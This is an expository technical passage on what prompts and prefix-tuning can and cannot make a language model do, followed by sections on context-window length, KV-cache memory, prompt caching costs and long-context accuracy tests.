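Two remedies work without access to the model's internals. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the second copy can attend to everything before it. Asking the model to reason step by step halved the gap between the arrangements, to 7.5 points, and removed 83% of the gap in a larger Gemini model. With demonstrations, the first remedy would mean repeating the query after them, although putting the demonstrations before a single query takes fewer tokens.

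## What a prefix can and cannot make a model do

Searching for a better template or demonstration order only helps if a good prompt exists. For some tasks there may be none, because the weights stay fixed and a prefix, whether soft or made of ordinary tokens, can only use what they already compute. One theory of these limits treats the prefix as evidence about the task, and another traces its effect through the attention calculation.

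### A prefix as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues describe training as practice on many tasks, where a task τ is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Each training step draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the sequence better. The network never receives the name of the task. The best possible predictor under these conditions is a mixture over all the tasks:

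P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far)

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(text so far | τ) × P(τ), where the prior P(τ) is how often the task appeared in training. A sufficiently flexible, fully trained network approximates this mixture.

On this account, a prefix changes how much each task counts in the mixture but cannot add a task. A long enough prefix of ordinary tokens can make the model nearly optimal at a single task that training covered, but there may be no such prefix for other targets.

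### A worked example with coins

Suppose each task is a coin with its own chance of heads, θ, and training draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1. After a prefix of L tosses with h heads, the posterior and the prediction are

P(θ | prefix) ∝ θʰ (1 − θ)ᴸ⁻ʰ

P(heads next) = (1 + h) / (2 + L)

A developer who wants the model to predict a coin with θ = 0.2 could use three tails as the prefix, which gives a prediction of 1/5. A prefix of 98 tosses with 19 heads also gives 1/5 (20/100). The predictions differ after the next toss, because a head would raise the first to 2/6 but the second only to 21/101.

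| Prefix | Predicted chance of heads | Standard deviation of the posterior | Prediction after another head | Prediction after another tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tails | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 19 heads in 98 tosses | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

After three tails, many values of θ remain plausible, so one head changes the prediction a lot. After the longer prefix, one head changes it much less. Greater precision therefore requires a longer prefix, and halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many tosses.

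The formula depends on the number of heads but not on their order, so an ideal predictor of coin tosses is not sensitive to order. Order effects in language models must therefore arise either because the models only approximate the ideal mixture or because the order of items carries information in their training text.

Now suppose the target is a mixture. Someone picks one of two coins at random, with θ = 0.2 or θ = 0.8, and keeps tossing it. The ideal predictor starts with a 0.5 probability of heads, moves to 0.68 after one head, and soon settles near 0.2 or 0.8. A prefix with 49 heads in 98 tosses also starts the model at 0.5, but after another head the prediction is only 0.505, because the model behaves as if the coin were fair. With no prefix, the prediction after one head is 0.67, which is close to ideal, but after five heads in a row it is 0.86 instead of 0.80.

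No prefix of tosses solves this problem, because the posterior above has a single peak, at h/L, and the target has two equal peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. Genewein and colleagues show that the same holds whenever the prior and the likelihood are both log-concave, which rules out a posterior with more than one peak.

The limit comes from the training tasks, not from prompting itself. If training had used only two coins, with θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would preserve an even mixture of the two. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that runs its prefix as a program and predicts with whatever mixture the program specifies, though they call the construction artificial.

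### What small networks did with the coins

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on sequences of 100 tosses from random coins. One was a Transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. They then adapted each network to a target using sequences of 50 tosses and tested it on sequences of 200. The prefixes had six positions. For prefixes made of ordinary tokens, the researchers tried every possible sequence of six tosses.

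| Starting network and target | Best prefix of six tosses | Soft prefix of six vectors | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random coins; one coin, θ = 0.2 | Not optimal | Optimal in both networks | Very good with most methods |
| Trained on random coins; mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | Not optimal | Better than no tuning, but not optimal | Optimal with some methods, including full tuning, and LoRA in the Transformer |
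| Untrained Transformer; mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 | Ineffective | Close to optimal up to 50 tosses, then much worse | LoRA very effective |

Six tosses fail for the single coin because the ideal prediction is 0.125 with no heads and 0.25 with one head, and in both cases it keeps changing as more tosses arrive. A soft prefix does not have this restriction. It put the Transformer into internal states that no sequence of tosses produced, yet the later predictions remained stable.

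Soft prefixes also failed on the mixture, and lengthening them from 6 to 25 vectors brought only marginal gains. This result, from experiments on two small networks, matches the Bayesian prediction but does not follow from it, because the theory covers ordinary tokens and no task could have generated a trained vector.

The account fits the untrained Transformer less well, because that model had learned no tasks for the soft prefix to select. The prefix must have used the network's random calculations directly. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, which suggests that attention makes this kind of control easier.

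### What a prefix changes in one attention head

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit from the attention formula itself. Take one attention head and one position in the input. Let eⱼ be the exponential of its score for input token j, so that the attention weight is

Aⱼ = eⱼ / Σ eᵣ

Adding a prefix vector s with exponential score eₛ leaves every eⱼ unchanged and adds one term to the denominator:

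A′ⱼ = eⱼ / (eₛ + Σ eᵣ) = (1 − λ) Aⱼ, where λ = eₛ / (eₛ + Σ eᵣ)

The prefix takes a share λ of the attention, and all the input tokens lose the same proportion. If three tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half, they end up with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The head's output becomes

output′ = (1 − λ) × output + λ × vₛ

where vₛ is the prefix's value vector, which is the same for every input. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already treated λ as a gate between the two parts, and Petrov and colleagues used the formula to ask what a prefix cannot teach. A longer prefix adds a weighted average of several value vectors, which gives it more directions in which to push the output. Weight tuning can change the queries and keys, and so make a head attend to different tokens.

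Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences in small transformers they trained on number sequences. The "double histogram" task replaces each number with how often it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Tasks in the original training | Target task | Prefix-tuning | Weight tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0% | 85% (full) |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Each of the four | 90% to 98% | High (full) |
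| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four | Double histogram | 0% to 1% | 92% (LoRA) |

They conclude that a prefix can select or combine skills the model already has, but may not be able to teach one that needs a new attention pattern. The sorting model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that order. In the histogram test, LoRA and the prefix had the same number of trainable parameters, so parameter count does not explain the gap in their results.

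The sorting result was almost guaranteed, because the model had one layer with one head and the formula applies to it exactly. The histogram result is more informative because that model had several layers. But a training run that fails to find a suitable prefix does not prove that none exists.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) constructed a dataset of two examples and proved that, under mild assumptions about the weights, no prefix makes a one-layer transformer give the correct output for both. Each example has two tokens. The last token, x₀, is the same in both, but the correct output at that position differs.

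Since x₀ produces the same query in both examples, the prompt contributes the same vector p to both. Only its share can differ. If aᵢ is the attention output for example i without a prompt and bᵢ is the output it needs, then p must satisfy

(1 − λᵢ) aᵢ + λᵢ p = bᵢ for i = 1 and i = 2, with λᵢ between 0 and 1

A simplified case in two dimensions shows how this can fail. Let a₁ = (0, 1) and b₁ = (1, 0), and let a₂ = (0, −1) and b₂ = (−1, 0). In the first coordinate, the first example requires λ₁p = 1 and the second requires λ₂p = −1, so p would have to be both positive and negative. Adding more prompt vectors doesn't help, because together they still contribute a single p.

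In experiments with ten-dimensional tokens, adding more prompt vectors stopped reducing the error once the prompt reached a certain length. Tuning the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately after attention, reduced the error almost to zero, and so did LoRA.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also compare how many parameters each method needs. For some datasets with n examples, a prompt needs at least n vectors of dimension d, or n × d numbers. For LoRA, a number of parameters proportional to n × d is always enough. These two figures grow at the same rate, so prompt tuning might need more parameters than LoRA, but the comparison doesn't establish that it does.

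Their result for several layers depends on the strict condition that neither the attention nor the feed-forward part of any layer increases the distance between two inputs. Different inputs then always produce different outputs, so no prompt can fit data in which two inputs share an output. The condition becomes harder to meet as the prompt vectors grow, and when the researchers tuned a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the prompt's vectors grew steadily as the error fell. The result therefore has little bearing on language models in practice.

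### What later layers add

The rule about relative attention holds only within a layer. As *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, prefixes at lower layers change the queries, keys and values of higher ones. Petrov and colleagues work through the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output for token i without a prefix, αᵢ the share of its attention that the prefix takes, and μ the prefix's value vector. If H combines the second layer's query and key matrices, its score between tokens i and j becomes

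(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) μᵀHtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢᵀHμ + αᵢαⱼ μᵀHμ

The term with μᵀHtⱼ can raise the score of some tokens j above others, so the prefix can change what the second layer attends to. However, only tᵢᵀHtⱼ compares the two tokens, and the prefix can only scale it. Weight tuning can change H, and therefore how the tokens are compared.

The cross-layer effect appears to be large in full-size language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, inspected attention in the last layer of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and found that prefix-tuning had changed it considerably. They argue that fixed attention patterns therefore cannot explain why prefix-tuning does badly in such models. Their attention maps do not show that a prefix can produce every pattern a task might need.

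### Models built to obey their prefix

Several proofs show that a suitable transformer can do almost anything with the right prefix. In a follow-up to their work on limits, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, constructed a single attention head that can approximate any continuous function f of one input vector x on a sphere. The prefix stores sample points p₁ to pₙ together with the function's values there, and the head computes

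f(x) ≈ Σ exp(c x·pₖ) f(pₖ) / Σ exp(c x·pₖ)

This is a weighted average in which nearby sample points count most, and a larger c makes the average more local. It is consistent with the earlier limit because the relative attention among input tokens stays the same. The head gives almost all its attention to the prefix, and the part of the prefix it uses depends on x. For functions of a sequence of T vectors, a construction with T + 2 attention layers is enough.

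The guarantee relies on extremely long prefixes. In the smallest case the theorem covers, an eight-dimensional sphere, the bound on prefix length grows with the 378th power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error multiplies the bound by more than 10¹¹³, whereas a network with trainable weights would typically need 256 times as many parameters. Petrov and colleagues note that a tighter bound may exist. They also think training on real data is highly unlikely to produce their construction for sequences.

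Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use random weights instead of specially chosen ones. They prove that a soft prefix can make a single attention layer with such weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. They construct the prefix by solving linear equations so that the attention scores match those of a standard method for averaging nearby data points. This helps explain why Genewein and colleagues could control an untrained Transformer. But the network receives a single input vector, so the proof does not cover how a prefix could change the way input tokens interact.

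*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a different construction, an eight-layer transformer with an unusual activation function, that needs far fewer prompt tokens. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. All of these results concern what some transformer could do, and they don't establish which functions a prefix can produce in a particular model trained on text.

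### Ordinary tokens are more restricted

A one-token text prompt has V possible values in a vocabulary of V tokens, but there are Vⱽ ways to assign an answer token to every query token. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of these assignments. They also prompted LLaMA 7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, which gave 24,426 different completions. A partial search over single vectors found 46,812 different ten-token outputs.

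Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study length-limited prompts made of ordinary tokens. They prove that deciding whether such a prompt can bring a given transformer's error on a task below a set level is NP-complete, even if the task has only one question. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. Prompt search may still succeed in practice, since a developer usually needs a good prompt rather than the best one, and the search may be easier for a particular model than in the worst case.

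They also prove two results about length. If a transformer cannot produce a long answer without a prompt, a much shorter prompt will probably not help, because it has little influence on the later part of the answer. A prompt much longer than the answer will probably make the model respond identically to all queries with the same length and last token. They therefore advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

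That advice is hard to reconcile with results on classification, where the answer is often a single word and accuracy can keep rising past 2,000 demonstrations. Yu and colleagues describe their experiments as a minimal proof of concept. The theorem may describe extreme lengths or unusual models better than it describes the prompts people use.

### What counts as a new task

Both theories predict that prefixes fail on tasks that are new to the model, but neither gives a way to tell whether a task is new. In the coin experiments, the researchers can tell because they chose the training tasks. Even there, a coin with a bias that never came up in training does not count as a new task, because the model has learned to estimate any bias.

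Genewein and colleagues write that it may be hard to say what is substantially new to a frontier model. Nobody has a list of the tasks in the training data, and the models can run sophisticated algorithms on the contents of the prompt. For example, a transformer that has learned a general method for fitting straight lines can use examples in its prompt to fit a line that was not in its training data.

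Petrov and colleagues expect prompting to fail when a task requires knowledge that no general method can replace, such as translating into a language the model has never seen. Most of their results come from toy problems, and they leave open how far the results apply to large models. A model trained on a large part of the internet has already seen sorting in descending order, which was new to their one-layer transformer. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, especially if the developer has tried only a few wordings.

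### Prefix length in practice

Prefix-tuning came close to full tuning in Li and Liang's 2021 tests, but it has done worse in later and larger models. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared methods using one training example per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (3 billion), using a prefix of 32 vectors at each layer.

| Model and test | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
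|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, emotions (28 classes) | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, DBpedia topics (14) | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, date questions (6) | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5, emotions (28) | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, DBpedia topics (14) | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5, date questions (6) | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

They attribute this to a trade-off in the attention formula. The prefix and the input share a fixed total of attention, so lengthening either one leaves less for the other. If all positions had equal scores, 32 prefix vectors would receive half the attention when the input has 32 tokens, but only 1% when it has 3,168. Training can partly offset this by giving the prefix keys that attract far more attention than an average token's.

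Longer prefixes did move the model further from its original state. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the internal states match those of the untuned model, prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors scored 0.88, 0.82 and 0.80 in Qwen2.5, while LoRA scored 0.998. These figures don't show whether the answers got worse, and the study does not report accuracy for different prefix lengths. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the distribution of attention across the prefix positions stayed almost the same whatever the input, so the extra vectors added no flexibility.

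PrefixMemory-Tuning avoids the competition by moving the trained part out of the attention weights. The input keeps its full attention, and the layer adds a separate term, φ(q)M, where q is the query vector, φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. The method beat LoRA in all six comparisons. But it both removes the competition and replaces a set of vectors with a more flexible matrix, so the gain could come from either change. It also adds trained parameters inside the layer, so it is closer to weight tuning than to a prompt.

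The very low scores for prefix-tuning may also reflect poor training. Its accuracy of 5.6% on 28 classes is barely above the 3.6% expected from guessing. The researchers list a single learning rate, 0.00002, while Genewein and colleagues used 0.005, although for much smaller networks. A rate that suits full tuning may be too low for training only a few vectors.

A prefix's limited influence can help when the test data differ from the training data. Li and Liang found that prefix-tuning brought significant gains in such tests, but left open why. Lester and colleagues also found that soft prefixes tended to do better than full tuning on datasets from unfamiliar domains, such as questions from school textbooks.

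## What the context window holds and what filling it costs

Instructions, demonstrations and documents often nearly fill the context window, while a soft prefix rarely does because it takes up a few hundred positions at most. The window's length depends on how long the training texts were, how the model encodes positions, how much computation attention needs, and how much memory the earlier tokens occupy.

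### Training length and position encoding

The attention formula does not encode word order. In a single layer, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the final token's output unchanged, so the model needs another way to represent each token's position. GPT-3 added a trained position vector to each token's own vector. It had 2,048 position vectors, so it could not represent the position of a 2,049th token.

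Most open models now use rotary encoding, which has no such fixed list. It splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For pair i of a head with d numbers, the angle at position m is

m × θᵢ, where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

and b is a constant, originally 10,000. Suppose the angle between a query pair and a key pair is φ before rotation. With the query at position m and the key at position n, their contribution to the attention score is

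|q| × |k| × cos(φ + (m − n)θᵢ)

The positions appear only as the difference m − n, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the prompt.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In a head with 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Llama 2 was trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and the slowest pair turns 27 degrees over that distance. Over 32,768 tokens it would turn 217 degrees, an angle that pair never reached in training. The formula still gives a score at that angle, but the model was not trained to make that score useful.

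Position interpolation stretches the encoding by dividing every position by a constant. Dividing by eight gives token 32,768 the angles that token 4,096 used to have, so every angle is again within the range seen in training. But neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair now turns an eighth as far between them. Raising b also stretches the encoding. With b = 500,000, the value in Llama 3, the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn, while the fastest pair rotates as before. Developers usually follow either change with more training on long texts. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* compared versions of Llama 2 with windows of roughly 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Other groups had made the longer two in this way.

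Training on long texts from the start would be expensive, so developers tend to leave it until late in training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with a window of one million tokens. Training covered 45 trillion tokens. The sequences were 64,000 tokens long for the first 34 trillion, and DeepSeek then extended them to a million.

The software that runs a model can impose a smaller window than the model supports. In January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked a version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window to describe about 63,000 tokens of code. The reply seemed to cover only the last file. Willison explains in *20 posts tagged "long-context"* that the software had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had dropped the rest of the prompt. If a model ignores most of a long prompt, a developer should check this setting before blaming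 the model.

### Attention work and the KV cache

A prompt of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 attention scores per head in each layer under the causal mask, or about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples this work but only doubles the rest of the computation, which multiplies each token's vector by the weights.

In short prompts, the weights account for most of the computation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token for its weights, plus about 524,000 for each earlier token that attention covers. Attention needs as much computation as the weights at around the 30,000th token, and would need more than 30 times as much at the millionth.

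Standard code once stored all of a layer's scores at once. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), an engineering article from a software company, a million tokens would have needed a table of about 128 terabytes in Meta's Llama 1 with 65 billion weights, at two bytes per score and 64 heads. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, removed the table by computing the scores in small blocks and keeping only running totals. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

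What remains in memory is the KV cache, the stored keys and values of all tokens so far. Each new token needs them, and without the cache the model would have to process the whole prompt again for every token of its answer. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and stores each number in two bytes:

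2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

The cache for a million tokens would take about 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, a widely used AI chip. This model's window is 131,072 tokens, which fill about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so longer prompts reduce the number of people a chip can serve at once.

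The start-up Magic, quoted in Willison (2024), estimated that storing Llama 3.1 405B's cache for 100 million tokens would take 638 H100s per user. That model has 126 layers and the same key-value heads as the small one, so the formula gives a similar result of 52 terabytes, or about 645 H100s.

### Making the cache smaller

Three.dev gives the memory needed for a million tokens in a series of models. Its figures use binary units, in which the 131 gigabytes above would be 128.

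| Model | Main change | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights (2023) | Every head stores its own keys and values | 2.5 TB |
| Llama 2, 70 billion (2023) | Groups of heads share keys and values | 320 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | One compressed vector replaces the keys and values of all heads | 68.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Fewer bits per number | 46.9 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | Several tokens share one entry | 3.4 GB |
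| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Layers share entries, and numbers take about four bits | 890 MB |

Grouped-query attention, which Llama 2 adopted, keeps a separate query for each head but lets several heads share a key and value. With 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token in each layer and derives the keys and values of all heads from it.

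*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three kinds of saving that multiply together: smaller entries, fewer entries than tokens, and fewer layers with entries of their own. Its settings show where the 890 bytes per token come from. Only 4 of the model's 40 layers store a long-range cache, and the others either reuse one or look only at nearby text. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry holds 512 numbers at four bits, plus scaling factors, for a total of 288 bytes. A short additional key, used for searching, takes 68 bytes:

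2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

This is 1/147 of what the small Llama model needs, even though DeepSeek's model has 552 billion weights in its main network. This amount excludes each layer's separate cache for the most recent 128 tokens, which does not grow with the prompt.

The additional key is used for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier text. A component called the indexer gives every stored entry a rough score and picks the 512 highest. The main attention then covers only those entries and the latest 128 tokens. Most layers reuse a selection made by an earlier layer. In the second half of the network, only one layer searches the whole prompt, and later searches in that half are limited to 16,384 candidates. As a result, the computation for each new output token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.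 DeepSeek counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a sixteen-bit one, so this figure estimates the computing load on suitable hardware rather than the raw number of operations.

With sparse attention, text can be in the context window without directly affecting a given step. At a million tokens, the indexer selects only about one entry in 2,000 for a full-resolution layer to read at each step. Different layers and output tokens can use different selections, so the model may still draw on much more of the prompt over the course of an answer.

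DeepSeek reports that four-bit storage reduced performance only marginally and that the new model outperforms its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison with V4-Flash is weak evidence of how much compression hurts performance, because the new model is also considerably larger and was trained on different data. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the cache is compressed.

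In a few layers, the indexer still compares each token with all the earlier ones, so part of the work of reading a prompt grows with the square of its length. The start-up Subquadratic says it has removed this part. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the work of both selection and attention grows in proportion to length, and that at four million tokens an attention layer needs 575 times less computation to read the prompt than one with ordinary grouped-query attention. The company's timings fit this description. The first token arrives after 10.28 seconds for a million-token prompt and after 45.00 seconds for four million, which is 4.4 times as long. If work that grows with the square of the length had dominated, it would have taken close to 16 times as long.

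### Windows from 2020 to late 2026

Willison's posts record several of the older windows, and the makers' own pages give the current ones.

| Model | Year | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1,048,576 for input, at first only in a preview |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | About 1 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 10 million, according to Meta |
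| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 1 million |
| SubQ Savant | 2026 | 4 million |
| Fern 0.1 | 2026 | 10 million |

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of a million tokens for all four of the company's latest models, including the cheapest. That is about 700,000 words of English, or seven novels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's window as at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, so a developer cannot fill the whole window with documents.

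The usual maximum has thus hardly changed since early 2024, although a few companies offer more. Mirendil (2026), an AI research company, says Fern holds up to 10 million tokens, which it describes as enough for days of an AI agent's work. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that access was still "coming soon". SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that the start-up Refiant launched Protea, another model with a 10-million-token window, in July. These figures are limits on how much input a model accepts. The next section covers how accurately models use that input.

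### How many demonstrations fit

Banking-77 illustrates how many demonstrations the longer windows can hold. The task is to sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as a failed top-up or a lost card. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* reports 10,003 training examples and an average demonstration length of 27.4 tokens, including the label and formatting. Dividing each window's length by 27.4 gives the largest number of demonstrations it could hold, before subtracting space for the instruction, the query and the answer.

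| Window in tokens | Demonstrations that fit | Average per label |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 74 | 0.96 |
| 4,096 | 149 | 1.9 |
| 32,768 | 1,195 | 15.5 |
| 80,000 | 2,919 | 37.9 |
| 131,072 | 4,783 | 62.1 |
| 1,000,000 | All 10,003 | 129.9 |

With GPT-3's window, at least three of the 77 labels would have no demonstration. An instruction could give the model their names, but the list would displace some demonstrations. The whole training set takes about 274,000 tokens, just over a quarter of a one-million-token window. The true total is probably a little higher, because the average leaves out the longest 1% of demonstrations. The total also depends on the tokenizer.

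Filling the window also uses memory. If the full training set fit in the window, it would occupy 36 gigabytes in a cache like Llama 3.1 8B's and about 244 megabytes in one like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

A dataset of longer examples can still exceed a million tokens. SAMSum, a set of 14,732 chat conversations with summaries, averages 167.9 tokens per demonstration, or about 2.5 million tokens in total. A million-token window would hold only about 6,000 of the demonstrations, while SubQ Savant's window would hold them all.

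### Reusing the start of a prompt

Many requests begin with the same text. A company may send the same system prompt and demonstrations with every customer message, and a chat program sends the whole conversation again at every turn. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache from one request and loads it for the next request that starts with the same text, so the model only has to process the new part.

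Reuse works because the causal mask prevents a new ending from changing the keys and values of earlier tokens. A change near the beginning, however, can alter the keys and values of every later token. Inserting a word also shifts all later tokens to new positions, which changes their rotary angles. The match must therefore be exact, and any change in the shared part means recomputing everything after it, as Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation.

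Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how a developer sets this up. The prompt always starts with the tool descriptions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. The developer marks where the cached part should end. For each request, the service computes a short code, called a hash, from everything before the mark and looks for a stored entry with the same hash. Changing a tool description invalidates the entire cache, while changing the latest message invalidates only the end.

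A common mistake is to place the mark after something that differs in every request, such as the current time. The hash then never matches, and the developer pays to store a new cache each time without ever using it. Placing the time after the mark fixes this. On Anthropic's latest models, the shared part must also be at least 512 tokens long. By default the cache lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no extra charge. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to write, about one minute remains to send the next request before the cache expires.

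DeepSeek keeps its compressed long-range caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, which is practical partly because they are so small. It keeps the short-range caches in memory for only a few minutes. If they have expired, the model rebuilds them by rereading only the last 128 tokens of the stored text, although an exact reconstruction would need many more. The rebuilt states are approximate and depend on where the stored part ends, so the same prompt can produce slightly different internal states even without random sampling. DeepSeek finds that this barely affects response quality, though individual answers may still differ.

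### What long prompts cost

Prices for the main commercial models are in US dollars per million tokens and come from Anthropic's caching page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Storing a cache | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 for 5 minutes, 16.00 for an hour | Same rate |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 5.00 for 5 minutes, 8.00 for an hour | Same rate |
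| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 for 5 minutes, 0.20 for an hour | Five times the rate above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 for 30 minutes, 25.00 for 12 hours | Twice the rate above 272,000 tokens |

OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for new input and $0.40 for cached input. The storage price replaces the normal input price for the tokens it covers. With Fable 5.2, sending the same text twice costs 2 units without caching and 1.25 + 0.025 = 1.275 units with a five-minute cache, so caching saves money from the first reuse.

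Sending the 274,000 tokens of Banking-77 to Fable 5.2 costs about $2.19 per request, so classifying 1,000 messages would cost $2,193 without caching. With caching, the first request costs $2.74 and each later one about 5.5 cents, for a total of $57.50, if no more than five minutes pass between requests. These amounts exclude the messages themselves and the model's output.

A surcharge on long prompts can make a small increase in length expensive. GPT-6 Astra charges a higher rate for the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, and the same 10,003 demonstrations are just over that threshold. Without caching, the input would cost $5.48. Leaving out about 80 demonstrations would reduce that to $2.72.

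Long prompts have become cheaper since providers first offered million-token windows. In May 2024, Google charged $7 per million tokens for prompts over 128,000 tokens on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its new caching service halved the price of repeated text but added a storage fee of $4.50 per million tokens per hour, according to Willison. In August 2025, Anthropic charged double for input to Claude Sonnet 4 above 200,000 tokens. It dropped that surcharge for newer models in March 2026 (Anthropic, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*), but has since added a larger one for Haiku 5.5. Prices also reflect competition and how often customers send very long prompts, so a flat rate does not show that every token costs the provider the same to process.

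Caching also affects how much computation some remedies for prompt sensitivity require. Running a question under five phrasings of the instruction normally requires five caches if the instruction comes first. If the demonstrations come first, all five versions can share one cache of them. Reordering the demonstrations or choosing different ones for each query makes the cache unusable from the first change onward. The provider needs to process a fixed set only once, which *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* describes as a practical advantage.

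Even a cached prompt takes up its full length in the context window. It also adds computation to every answer, because with ordinary attention each new token still attends to all the stored ones.

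## How accuracy changes as the input grows

A model with a large context window may still answer poorly from a long input. Researchers test this by asking the same kind of question at several input lengths. Accuracy usually falls as the input grows, but how soon and how steeply depends on the question. Many models can find one distinctive sentence in a very long text, yet lose accuracy at much shorter lengths when they have to tell similar passages apart, follow a chain of facts or combine evidence from the whole input.

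### What the tests ask for

The best-known test is Needle in a Haystack, which the engineer Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else, and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can pass by matching words. Chroma, which sells document search software, considers the test too narrow because summarization and agent tasks require more than matching words.

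Other tests make the search harder. In MRCR, which OpenAI released, a user makes nearly the same request several times during a long conversation, such as asking for a poem about the same animal. The model must then return the reply to a particular request, such as the third, so it has to track the order of the replies as well as find them. The hardest version has eight such requests.

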